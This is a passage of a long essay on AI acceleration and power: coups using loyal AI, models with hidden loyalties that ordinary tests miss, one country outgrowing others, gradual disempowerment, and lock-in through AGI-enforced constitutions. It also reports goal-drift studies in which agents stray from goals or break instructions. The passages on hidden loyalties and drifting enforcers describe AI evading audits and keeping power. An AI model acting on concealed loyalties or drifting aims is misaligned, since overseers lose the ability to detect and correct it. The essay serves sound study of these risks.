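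Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) tries to estimate such limits from 207,000 research sessions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that output in computational fields would about double with AI's present abilities. In the most favourable scenario, AI does everything except physical work and output in these fields rises up to 16-fold, but biology and chemistry gain much less because they require laboratory work. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they suggest that tenfold progress is plausible in computer science and hard to achieve in medicine.

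Robots could in principle remove the limit. Anthropic's *Can we predict the jobs robots will do?* (2026) found that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, and are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect prices to depend on how many robots factories have built. If the cost of humanoid robots falls with production as it did for solar panels, a 100,000-fold increase in production would cut it by about 97.5%. Robots might then reach the 10% share much sooner, but only after an enormous investment in factories, which would take time.

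It is even harder to tell how much AI is speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much closer access but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

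None of this refutes a forecast about what happens after parity, which AI hasn't reached. A twofold gain from AI that helps with some tasks is weak evidence about AI that can do nearly all of them. But the growing backlog is a reason to doubt that extra thinking will substitute for experiments as easily as the main equation assumes. I expect the decade after parity to bring far more than a century of progress in software, and perhaps a few decades' worth in fields that depend on slow trials.

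Even if experiments are slow, many decisions could still be rushed. Better surveillance, more persuasive propaganda, and AI that replaces officials depend mainly on software, as do many of the questions about digital minds. New pathogens and atomically precise factories require more laboratory work. Slow experiments might therefore delay some of the weapons and most of the cures, but the political challenges might still arrive almost as quickly as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

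### Whether AI gives decision-makers time

AI can also help people make decisions. If a minister's advisers can work through a problem ten times as fast, the minister may have as much useful time to decide as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like developers to build tools for this early, including AI that checks claims as people make them, forecasts political events and tutors politicians on unfamiliar subjects. Both sides in a negotiation could also share their secrets with AI negotiators, which would find a deal and then delete everything except its terms.

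There is some evidence that this would work. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, reports that all the participating scientists thought AI had at least doubled their speed, and 31% thought it had made them more than ten times as fast. None of them fully trusted it, and they wrote most of the final report's content themselves. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that they followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, for example to have it checked or revised. AI evidently saves experts a lot of time, but they still spend some of that time deciding whether to trust its output.

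Suppose a government normally takes 100 days over an important decision. Analysis and drafting take 50, and ministers, legislators and foreign governments spend the other 50 reading, arguing and agreeing. If AI did the analysis and drafting instantly, the decision would still take 50 days. But if problems arrived ten times as fast, the government would have only ten days for each. To keep up, it would have to cut the time people spend on each decision from 50 days to ten.

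Some of the time these decisions take is easy to cut. A legislature can shorten a notice period, and officials can learn to use AI before an emergency. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best public models. Governments can also make some decisions in advance, such as by agreeing on measures that take effect once AI does half the work of machine-learning research. It is harder to hurry voters who need to understand a new constitution, or a rival who needs time to decide that an offer is sincere.

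Governments could also slow AI development. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on countries continuing to scale AI without agreeing to slow down, but people could change that default. They suggest pre-release testing under international agreement, or a lead large enough for the country in front to pause. They even suggest starting the intelligence explosion sooner, since improving algorithms now would leave less room for a sudden leap later. Starting sooner would spread the changes over more years but bring the first ones forward, so it would help only if people used the extra years well.

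The remaining way to keep up is to let AI make the decisions. This would remove the shortage of time, but people would no longer be making the choices that the extra time was supposed to improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a gradual handover of this kind among the grand challenges, because each step can look sensible while people lose influence. The outcome would also depend heavily on whose instructions the AI followed.

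## The view that whoever gains power first decides

Some people think that the first group to gain enough power will decide everything else. They reason that a group whose AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and workers might not need anyone else's consent. In their view, shared abundance, self-government and most other good end states will stay reachable only if that group wants them.

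### People who can refuse

Rulers have so far depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments also need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies, and that most of this works through voluntary cooperation. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces.

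In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) argues that owners of capital, skilled professionals and other workers have needed each other throughout history. If AI and robots did the work, a country's wealth and military strength would no longer depend on its population. Its elites might then want to undo reforms such as public education, and would have no incentive to support a universal basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk. The argument depends on elites acting mostly from self-interest, which they often but not always do.

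*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how somebody could exploit the change. It identifies three risk factors, the first of which is AI systems loyal to one person. A president might fill the ministries and the army with AI that puts the president's orders above the law. Such AI would carry out an illegal order, whereas a human official can leak it, delay it or resign.

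An AI model's loyalties can also be hidden. Someone with enough control over how a company trains its models might make them serve that person's interests in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. Governments and armies could then buy the models without knowing this. The courts, the legislature and the rival ministries would still exist, but AI with the same hidden loyalty might be doing the work in each of them. If these models helped to build their successors, they might also pass the loyalty on to them.

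The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials with AI far more capable than anyone else's would in effect have an enormous staff of strategists, engineers and lawyers. This could be dangerous even if the AI had no unusual loyalties and just did what its users asked, because nobody outside the group could ask it for help resisting them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments establish rules against using AI for coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several independent parties have access to powerful systems. There may be some time to do this. So far, robots can cheaply replace people in very few jobs, so officials and analysts will probably become dispensable before soldiers do. In the meantime, a would-be ruler would need troops, though perhaps fewer if AI could identify opponents early.

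### How a small lead could grow

A coup decides who rules one country, but to determine the future of the whole world, a group would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could gain this advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone.

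If two countries grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. AGI and capable robots might end this pattern, because a country could use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output and so still more workers. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew.

Suppose two countries produce 55% and 45% of the world's output and don't trade or copy each other's technology. Each grows at a rate proportional to its size, starting at 5% a year for the larger country and 4.1% for the smaller. Output follows the equation that Forethought uses in its own illustration:

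*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

*Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years since the start, and *k* sets the pace. With *k* at 1/1,100, the results are:

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| 10 | 110 | 76 | 59% |
| 15 | 220 | 116 | 65% |
| 18 | 550 | 171 | 76% |
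| 19 | 1,100 | 202 | 84% |
| 19.9 | 11,000 | 242 | 98% |

The equation gives infinite output in year 20, so it must stop being accurate before then. But the larger country doesn't need near-infinite output to pull away. By year 19 it is growing at 100% a year and produces five times as much as its rival.

The smaller country follows the same path, always about 4.4 years behind. The gap widens because the larger country gets more done in 4.4 years as growth speeds up. Even a much shorter lead matters more when growth is faster. If output doubles every 30 years, roughly as it has recently, a leader four months ahead produces less than 1% more. If output doubles every year, the same leader produces 26% more, and if it doubles every month, 16 times as much. Forethought thinks it plausible that AI labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double within weeks, but acknowledges that most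 economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead of the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to pull ahead by refusing to trade. The United States might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would take it from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

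A bloc that stopped trading with everyone else and outgrew them might come to regret the precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth stop trading with the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A single country faces less of this risk, since its government can stop one half of the economy from cutting off the other.

The most serious objection is that followers can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover each technology, while others can buy the product and take it apart, or train their own models on the leader's outputs. Much of the world's manufacturing would also stay abroad. Forethought imagines American AI telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. Those robots, and the robots they build, would end up in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow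 the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. American companies would lose sales, and many voters would dislike impoverishing other democracies. A small group that had taken over the government with obedient AI would worry less about sales and voters, so a coup at home could be a step towards domination abroad.

Diffusion might also slow down, because once AI does nearly all the research, few people will know anything worth leaking. A leader could also try to take over unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that dominated the Solar System would dominate economically. But it isn't clear that a country with 60% of the world's output could seize much more than 60% of what is in space.

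### How concentrated AI was in 2026

Several companies were close to the frontier in 2026. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI scored models from four American companies, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, at 159, 157, 156 and 155 on its index of AI capabilities. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152, and anyone could download its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

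Epoch AI found that the best of these open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, compared with three months in its estimate from an earlier period. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post from the same month, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The longer estimate may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

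Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, came closer. The AI newsletter Interconnects reported that it ranked third on one independent index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max, although Moonshot had far fewer resources than either company. This supports the view that rivalry will keep power spread out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one possible outcome of the first AGI in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments adapt without much trouble.

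Investors have bet heavily against that outcome. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the stock market valuations OpenAI and Anthropic hoped for depended on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. Anthropic went public in November and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If businesses can get most of what they need from cheap open models, such valuations will be hard to justify. For now, they let a few companies raise far more money for computing power than their followers can.

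A model's weights are of little use without computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Even at one byte each, the parameters would take 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, and running a million copies would take huge data centres. Two countries with the same weights could therefore have very different numbers of AI workers.

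The United States has been trying to control who gets that computing power. It already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips remotely in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

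The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to close a loophole that threatened national security, and that the United States still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The rule is therefore weak evidence of an attempt to outgrow everyone else. But Forethought thought the most likely route to that outcome was for the United States and its allies to extend export controls to leave authoritarian countries behind, and the rule is a step of that kind.

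The case for rivalry is good for the present, when being four months behind does a country little harm, but it would be weaker in an intelligence explosion. Comparisons of published models also leave out models that companies use only internally. Rivalry between countries doesn't protect people from their own government, either. The United States and China could balance each other perfectly even if each had a single ruler.

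### If nobody seizes anything

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different way for people to lose control, in which companies, governments and individuals replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better. In their scenario, this happens without a coup or any AI system plotting against anyone.

According to this argument, societies serve people's interests as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and economies and states can't work without people. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did the work, workers would lose most of that income and have less to spend. Companies would then have less reason to make what people want and more reason to supply whoever or whatever had the money.

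States might change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without asking much of their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them. The comparison has limits, since Norway remained a democracy after it became a major oil exporter. But Norway was already a democracy and still taxes its citizens heavily.

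Culture depends on people too. Beliefs that badly harm their followers have usually died out when the communities that held them failed, but such beliefs might keep spreading if AI systems produced most of the media and passed ideas to one another.

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would use one of these systems, the state, to correct another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden onto the state while weakening people's influence over it, because citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it for money. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI outbids them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs.

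*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But if millions of people lost their incomes, falling sales or an angry electorate might cut off investment in AI while people still had some leverage. Carvalho even thinks GDP could shrink dramatically if machines replaced people. An interruption would give people another chance to change course, but companies would still have the same reasons to automate afterward.

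### When it would be too late

The last good opportunity to stop a coup may come before it begins. If an army adopts AI whose loyalties nobody has checked, the outcome could depend on hidden loyalties that the legislature discovers too late. Whether the new regime could then make itself permanent is a separate question.

Gradual disempowerment has no such date. Elections might still take place and incomes might still be rising when people lose the ability to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find the thresholds beyond which this happens, and suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complex legislation has become. Nobody yet knows what level of any of these would be too high.

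The remedies also differ. Protecting a country against a coup depends mostly on who can command AI, so it calls for audits, legal limits and shared access. To slow gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They admit that limits on AI will probably be stopgaps, because companies will try to get round them and countries that adopt them may fall behind.

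A country could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. Imagine ten AI companies of equal size, all with honest, law-abiding models that would refuse to help with a coup. Each company replaces its managers with AI because the other nine are doing so, and the government automates its offices to keep up with a foreign rival. Nobody breaks the law or gains control of the rest. Thirty years later, people own little, do no work that anyone needs, and vote for politicians who can't understand the laws they pass.

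Competition would have prevented domination in that country but hastened the loss of human influence. Carvalho similarly thinks the danger of a few frontier companies dominating the economy depends on how easily rivals can copy them, but that the breakdown of mutual dependence between elites and everyone else does not depend on this. Open-weight models are therefore a much better answer to fears of a takeover than of gradual disempowerment. Coordination to slow automation has the opposite weakness, because an authority strong enough to restrain every company would be an attractive target for a takeover.

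### Spreading AI or restricting it

Once a company publishes a model's weights, a ruler can't easily take them away from opponents, and nobody can take them away from criminals. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so anyone who could run the model had a chance to attack users before they were protected. In Scientific American, OpenAI's Dean Ball goes much further, calling a world dominated by open-weight models a "dystopian hellscape", though OpenAI has a commercial interest in preventing such a world.

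The risk of domination depends on how far the strongest systems are ahead of everyone else's, while the risk of misuse depends on how capable the publicly available systems are. Delaying a release can therefore reduce misuse without giving anyone a lasting advantage, if progress is slow enough. For example, a company could give a new model to the makers of browsers, banking software and hospital equipment six months before publishing its weights, so that they have time to find and fix flaws in their products. In an intelligence explosion, however, six months might also be long enough for the company or its government to get far ahead of everyone else.

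Even if the weights stay private, legislatures, courts, independent auditors and allied governments could all use the strongest models, with the same safeguards against making weapons or attacking computers. This is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommend, and it probably offers the best protection against a coup at a tolerable risk of misuse. It works only if the groups with access are really independent. Giving access to five agencies that answer to the same president would create five places for thieves to steal from without restraining the president.

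## How early institutions and values could become permanent

A group that seized power during the transition would still have to keep it. Rulers have always lost control in the end, because they die, their successors want other things, officials interpret orders in their own way, and inventions, disasters or foreign armies upset their plans. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that AI could weaken all of these causes within a few decades. The values of whoever held power then might last about as long as civilisation.

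In the terms of the Ergodic Theorem, he is claiming that society could enter an absorbing state, meaning one it never leaves. The Ehrenfest urn would have such a state if the game stopped permanently once every ball was red. All the balls will eventually be red at the same time, so this rule change alone would determine the long-run result.

### An AI that enforces a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* how an institution could become permanent. MacAskill's summary of their argument starts with a dominant power, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, that wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It would take four steps:

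1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI could run the country itself, or settle disputes for police and military AI that obeys the constitution and stops anyone from building armed AI that doesn't.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the systems doing the enforcing still have their original aims, since they will change as they learn.

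The stored copies protect against accidents. Suppose there are five sites, each with a 1% chance of burning down in any year, and the government replaces lost copies by the following year. If the fires are independent, all five sites would burn down in the same year about once every ten billion years. A war or a saboteur could hit all five at once, so the real risk would be higher.

Reloading the original AGI protects against drift. If each generation of enforcers checks only the next one, and each handover has a 1% chance of letting a serious change through, the original aims have a 37% chance of surviving 100 handovers. The reloaded AGI can compare the hundredth generation directly with the first, so a later check may catch a change that an earlier one missed.

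MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that religions and political systems have survived for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions exactly. But people can still reinterpret an exact copy, as American judges have done with a constitution written in 1787. Storing the AGI would preserve an interpreter as well as the text, and MacAskill compares reloading it to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what they meant.

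Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, by building it into all their police and military AI. A country that won the race to superintelligence might then be unable to break its promise to share power, because its own army wouldn't carry out the order. Each side would need to verify that the other's AI had the agreed aims, which MacAskill thinks would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AGI's weights clearly. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country could bind itself without a partner, for instance by committing irrevocably to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if retaliation would hurt it too.

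Governments have already begun to argue about what the documents that encode AI models' values should contain. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes a wide-ranging effort by the US government to influence those values through executive orders, procurement rules and other means. Developers can still rewrite the documents and retrain their models, so the values are not yet permanent.

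### Rulers who live and citizens who agree

Digital minds wouldn't age, and their owners could copy them. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI that closely imitated his personality. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin, and the regime might have lasted indefinitely. But copies of a man who trusted nobody might not trust each other, and only one of them could be in charge. An immortal ruler served by loyal AI would probably have a more secure hold on power.

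Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation. His argument would no longer apply if the people who wrote the constitution were still alive a thousand years later. MacAskill suspects that, over long enough periods, we should treat someone's future self as a different person, with as much right to a new constitution as a grandchild has.

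Even people who accept death could pass on their values by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. If a dictator could use such choices to make every citizen sincerely approve of the regime, it would not need secret police.

Values could also become permanent without a dictator. If parents in 1800 could have chosen their daughters' opinions, they probably would not have chosen support for women's suffrage. An idea associated with the physicist Max Planck is that science advances when older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop because each generation gave the next the views that were respectable at the time.

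Adults might also edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of the faith whatever the evidence. Someone else could adopt a desire to obey a particular teacher, along with a desire to go on wanting this, which would protect the first desire from change.

Even people who only wanted to make their preferences consistent could end up with very different values. Suppose someone ranks liberty above equality, equality above tradition, and tradition above liberty. To be consistent, they must reverse one of these rankings, and each choice puts a different value on top. A passing mood could determine which value they rank highest for a very long time.

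### When inventions run out

A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* gives a simpler argument that doesn't depend on any of these technologies. Institutions and values change largely because technology, economies and populations change. Those changes will slow greatly after an intelligence explosion and the settlement of space, so institutions and values will change more slowly too.

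MacAskill makes a similar point about technological maturity, the stage at which people have made every major invention. No new invention would then upset the existing order, and leaders would have AI that could foresee floods, epidemics and most of their own mistakes. Leaders might not have to wait for maturity. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that they could ban new technology.

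The commenter's argument is weakest at the word "largely". The Roman Empire went from persecuting Christians to making Christianity its official religion in under four centuries, though its technology changed very little in that time. People may keep changing their minds after technology stops advancing, unless someone has used the other mechanisms to prevent it.

### Who gets the stars

MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems will be easier to defend than to take, though he isn't confident. On Earth, rulers have often lost territory to invaders because periods that favoured defenders, such as the age of castles, ended when somebody invented a better way to attack. In space, an attacker would have to move its forces across light-years while the defender watched them coming. It couldn't aim accurately from home, because its information would be years old and the defender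 could keep moving the targets at random. The defender could also surround the system with dust. A ship that hit a one-milligram grain at 90% of the speed of light would release as much energy as 28 tonnes of TNT. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy everything worth taking.

If nobody can take a star system by force, who owns the stars in the long run will depend heavily on how people first divide them up, even if owners can later trade them or give them away. An equal division by population would give Americans about 4% of the stars, and an auction might give them a quarter, in line with their share of world output. A rule of first come, first served might give them nearly everything. The United States could have about 99% of the world's rocket launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is flying, according to Forethought (2026), though Americans would have to keep their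 lead until ships could leave the Solar System.

That lead may not last, since rivals could build their own rockets, or jam or hack American ones, or attack launch sites. But the allocation could come sooner than people expect. MacAskill cites an estimate that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small ships to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. Each ship could carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and then a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

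Existing law does not settle who may claim resources in space. Since 2015, the United States has let its citizens own and sell whatever they extract from asteroids and the Moon, but it remains unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty. MacAskill would like new space laws to make any claim outside the Solar System conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a provision might meet little resistance now, while hardly anyone takes the subject seriously.

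Fixed borders wouldn't fix everything. MacAskill notes that ideas could still spread between star systems even if none ever changed hands.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could become permanent without having all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be very confident of staying in power for only the next ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone knew how to make a regime permanent, and he thinks passing it is probably already possible.

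The argument depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first decade. If the risk stays at 10%, the regime has a 35% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk halves every decade, its chance of never falling is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which comes to about 0.81, or 81%. Nearly all the danger comes early. The regime has an 18.2% chance of falling in its first 50 years, and only another 0.5% chance of falling at any time after that.

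A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of falling shrinks quickly enough for the sum of all future risks to be finite. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every decade, the risks add up to 20%. If the risk is 10% in the first decade, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, it also shrinks towards zero, but the risks add up to infinity, so the regime is certain to fall eventually. The table compares these cases with one in which the risk halves until it reaches 0.1% and then stays there.

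| Risk in each decade | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0% |
| Halves, but never below 0.1% | 81% | 74% | 30% | 0% |
| Halves every decade | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

MacAskill's example reaches the bottom row, where the regime lasts forever, only if each successive stretch is safer as well as longer. If the stretches double in length from 10 years to 20, 40 and so on, and each carries the same 10% chance of failure, the regime has a 35% chance of lasting ten stretches, or over 10,000 years, but it will still fall eventually.

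Endless halving of the risk also seems less plausible than a floor. Rulers can deal with the dangers they know about, such as rebellious generals, but as they do, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from dangers nobody has thought of. For example, a flaw in the AI that enforces the constitution might go unnoticed for centuries. But a floor isn't much comfort to people living under the regime, because the table shows that even a regime that is certain to fall could outlast every institution in history.

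The same process can favour caution. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a one-month pause in AI development could give leaders enough time to see that they need a second month, and then several more.

### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century. He gives no calculation, but bases the estimate on several judgements. He thinks that AGI will probably arrive this century and that, more likely than not, explosive technological progress will follow. He expects this progress to concentrate power and make the mechanisms above available, and he thinks it fairly likely that some of those in power will use them.

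A reduction of a third could mean a one-in-three chance that this century settles the future's value completely and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. Assuming a 90% chance of AGI, a 60% chance that explosive progress follows, and a 60% chance that somebody then makes a lasting settlement gives a similar figure, 32%. This estimate depends heavily on the premise about permanence. If the chance of a lasting settlement is only 20%, the result falls to 11%.

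*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that reducing the variance might hardly change the expected value. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, tossing a coin today to settle which it will be removes all the variance but leaves the expected value at 50. This is right, so the one-third figure can't by itself show that working on lock-in is worthwhile. People also have to know which outcomes are better and be able to make them more likely.

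### Whether an AI would keep its aims

Nobody has tested whether an AI's aims can stay the same for a century, but researchers have some evidence from single long tasks. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent AI agents in a simulated hedge fund kept to their goal under pressure, but often strayed from it when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were much more likely to break instructions that conflicted with values they held strongly, such as privacy. An AI that had only learned to recite a constitution might therefore not follow it for long.

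A frozen copy of an AI can't drift in storage, but when the government reloads it, it has no information about the intervening years, so somebody has to brief it. The systems it is supposed to check may write that briefing. If an AI can pick up drift from what it reads, the copy might approve exactly the changes it was supposed to catch. The copy and its successors may also share blind spots, a problem that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies in any scheme that uses AI to verify similar AI. The paper treats alignment as ongoing maintenance that fails unless institutions keep improving their oversight.

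One way to preserve a commitment is to have each AI refuse to help build a successor that lacks it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers this as a way for the United States to guarantee that its AI will never help it trample on other countries. The paper warns that such a guarantee would be hard to maintain over many generations of AI. Developers would also have to give up the ability to change the AI's goals, so any mistakes they had made would be locked in along with the good principles.

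*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that an AI doesn't keep its values in a separate module that could stay fixed while the rest of it learns. On this view, an intelligent system copes with an unpredictable world partly by balancing many different values, so an AI with one unchanging aim would be brittle. Defenders of the lock-in argument could reply that the constitution can contain many values and rules for its own amendment. Such a constitution would make the regime more durable but leave more of the future undecided.

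If the AI's aims drifted, people wouldn't necessarily get their freedom back. The AI might keep control of the army while its interpretation of the constitution changed, which could create a lasting order that nobody had chosen.

### Who would want permanence

MacAskill uses two historical cases to show how often rulers have wanted to make their beliefs permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. The English case also shows how easily a successor could undo a monarch's efforts once that monarch had died.

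He argues that the wish is reasonable from the ruler's point of view. Keeping power helps people protect whatever they value, and giving it up risks handing it to someone they consider evil. A liberal government might think it reckless to leave any chance of a fascist one. Rulers who expected to live indefinitely would have selfish reasons too.

People might also accept permanent institutions for the sake of safety. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical strong world government that would reduce the risk of human extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. If human survival without this government would be worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Frightened governments might still choose it, because the terrorists would be an immediate danger,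 while the loss of value would be spread over the whole future.

Still, a dictator may want to stay in power without wanting to make the rules permanent. Handing enforcement to an incorruptible AI would mean giving up the ability to change the constitution, which many dictators would rather keep. They might use it well. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that immortals could learn more from their mistakes than mortals do. Forethought is less hopeful, because a dictator could discover what is good and not care, or avoid finding out for fear of being persuaded.

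Institutions and values could become permanent even if most rulers don't want them to. If each new ruler has a 5% chance of both wanting permanence and achieving it, the chance that at least one of the first 14 will do so is just over 50%.

### Rivals

A regime with serious rivals has to keep adapting, or they may overtake it. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, argues that he confuses two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any departure from its wishes. Or competition among many groups might continue until the values that compete best become the most common. Early decisions would matter a great deal if one power took over, but perhaps very little if competition determined which values spread.

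Even a world government could create its own rivals by settling other stars. The nearest is more than four light-years away, so getting a reply from there would take over eight years, and a message across the Milky Way would take tens of thousands. A settlement whose AI's values drifted could become independent long before anyone on Earth found out. The government may also have to deal with aliens. MacAskill thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if life on Earth died out.

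If star systems are easy to defend, the original regime could hold its territory against rebels and aliens but couldn't conquer theirs. Its constitution might last forever at home but have no force elsewhere.

The transition could be decisive even if no constitution lasts. Karnofsky considers a future in which no particular feature of the world is ever permanent and billions of unpredictable years remain. He argues that this century could still be humanity's most important, because it would be people's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. Only that change would have to be irreversible for his argument to hold.

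## The view that early choices fade or that outcomes converge

Nobody has built a constitution that an AI enforces, and people who tried to lock in the future with weaker tools mostly failed. Some sceptics conclude from this that today's decisions about AI will matter less than others fear. Other sceptics think that competition will determine the outcome whatever anyone intends, that careful thinkers will end up with similar values, or that AI will spread too slowly for any one decade to be decisive. These arguments give one another little support. For instance, if competition determines the outcome, the values of careful thinkers hardly matter.

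### Most attempts to bind the future fail

According to the wash-out argument, the effects of a decision eventually get lost among the effects of later events. Constitutions are a good test because their drafters usually want them to last. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 had a median lifespan of 19 years. In an earlier paper, they estimated that only 19% reach the age of 50.

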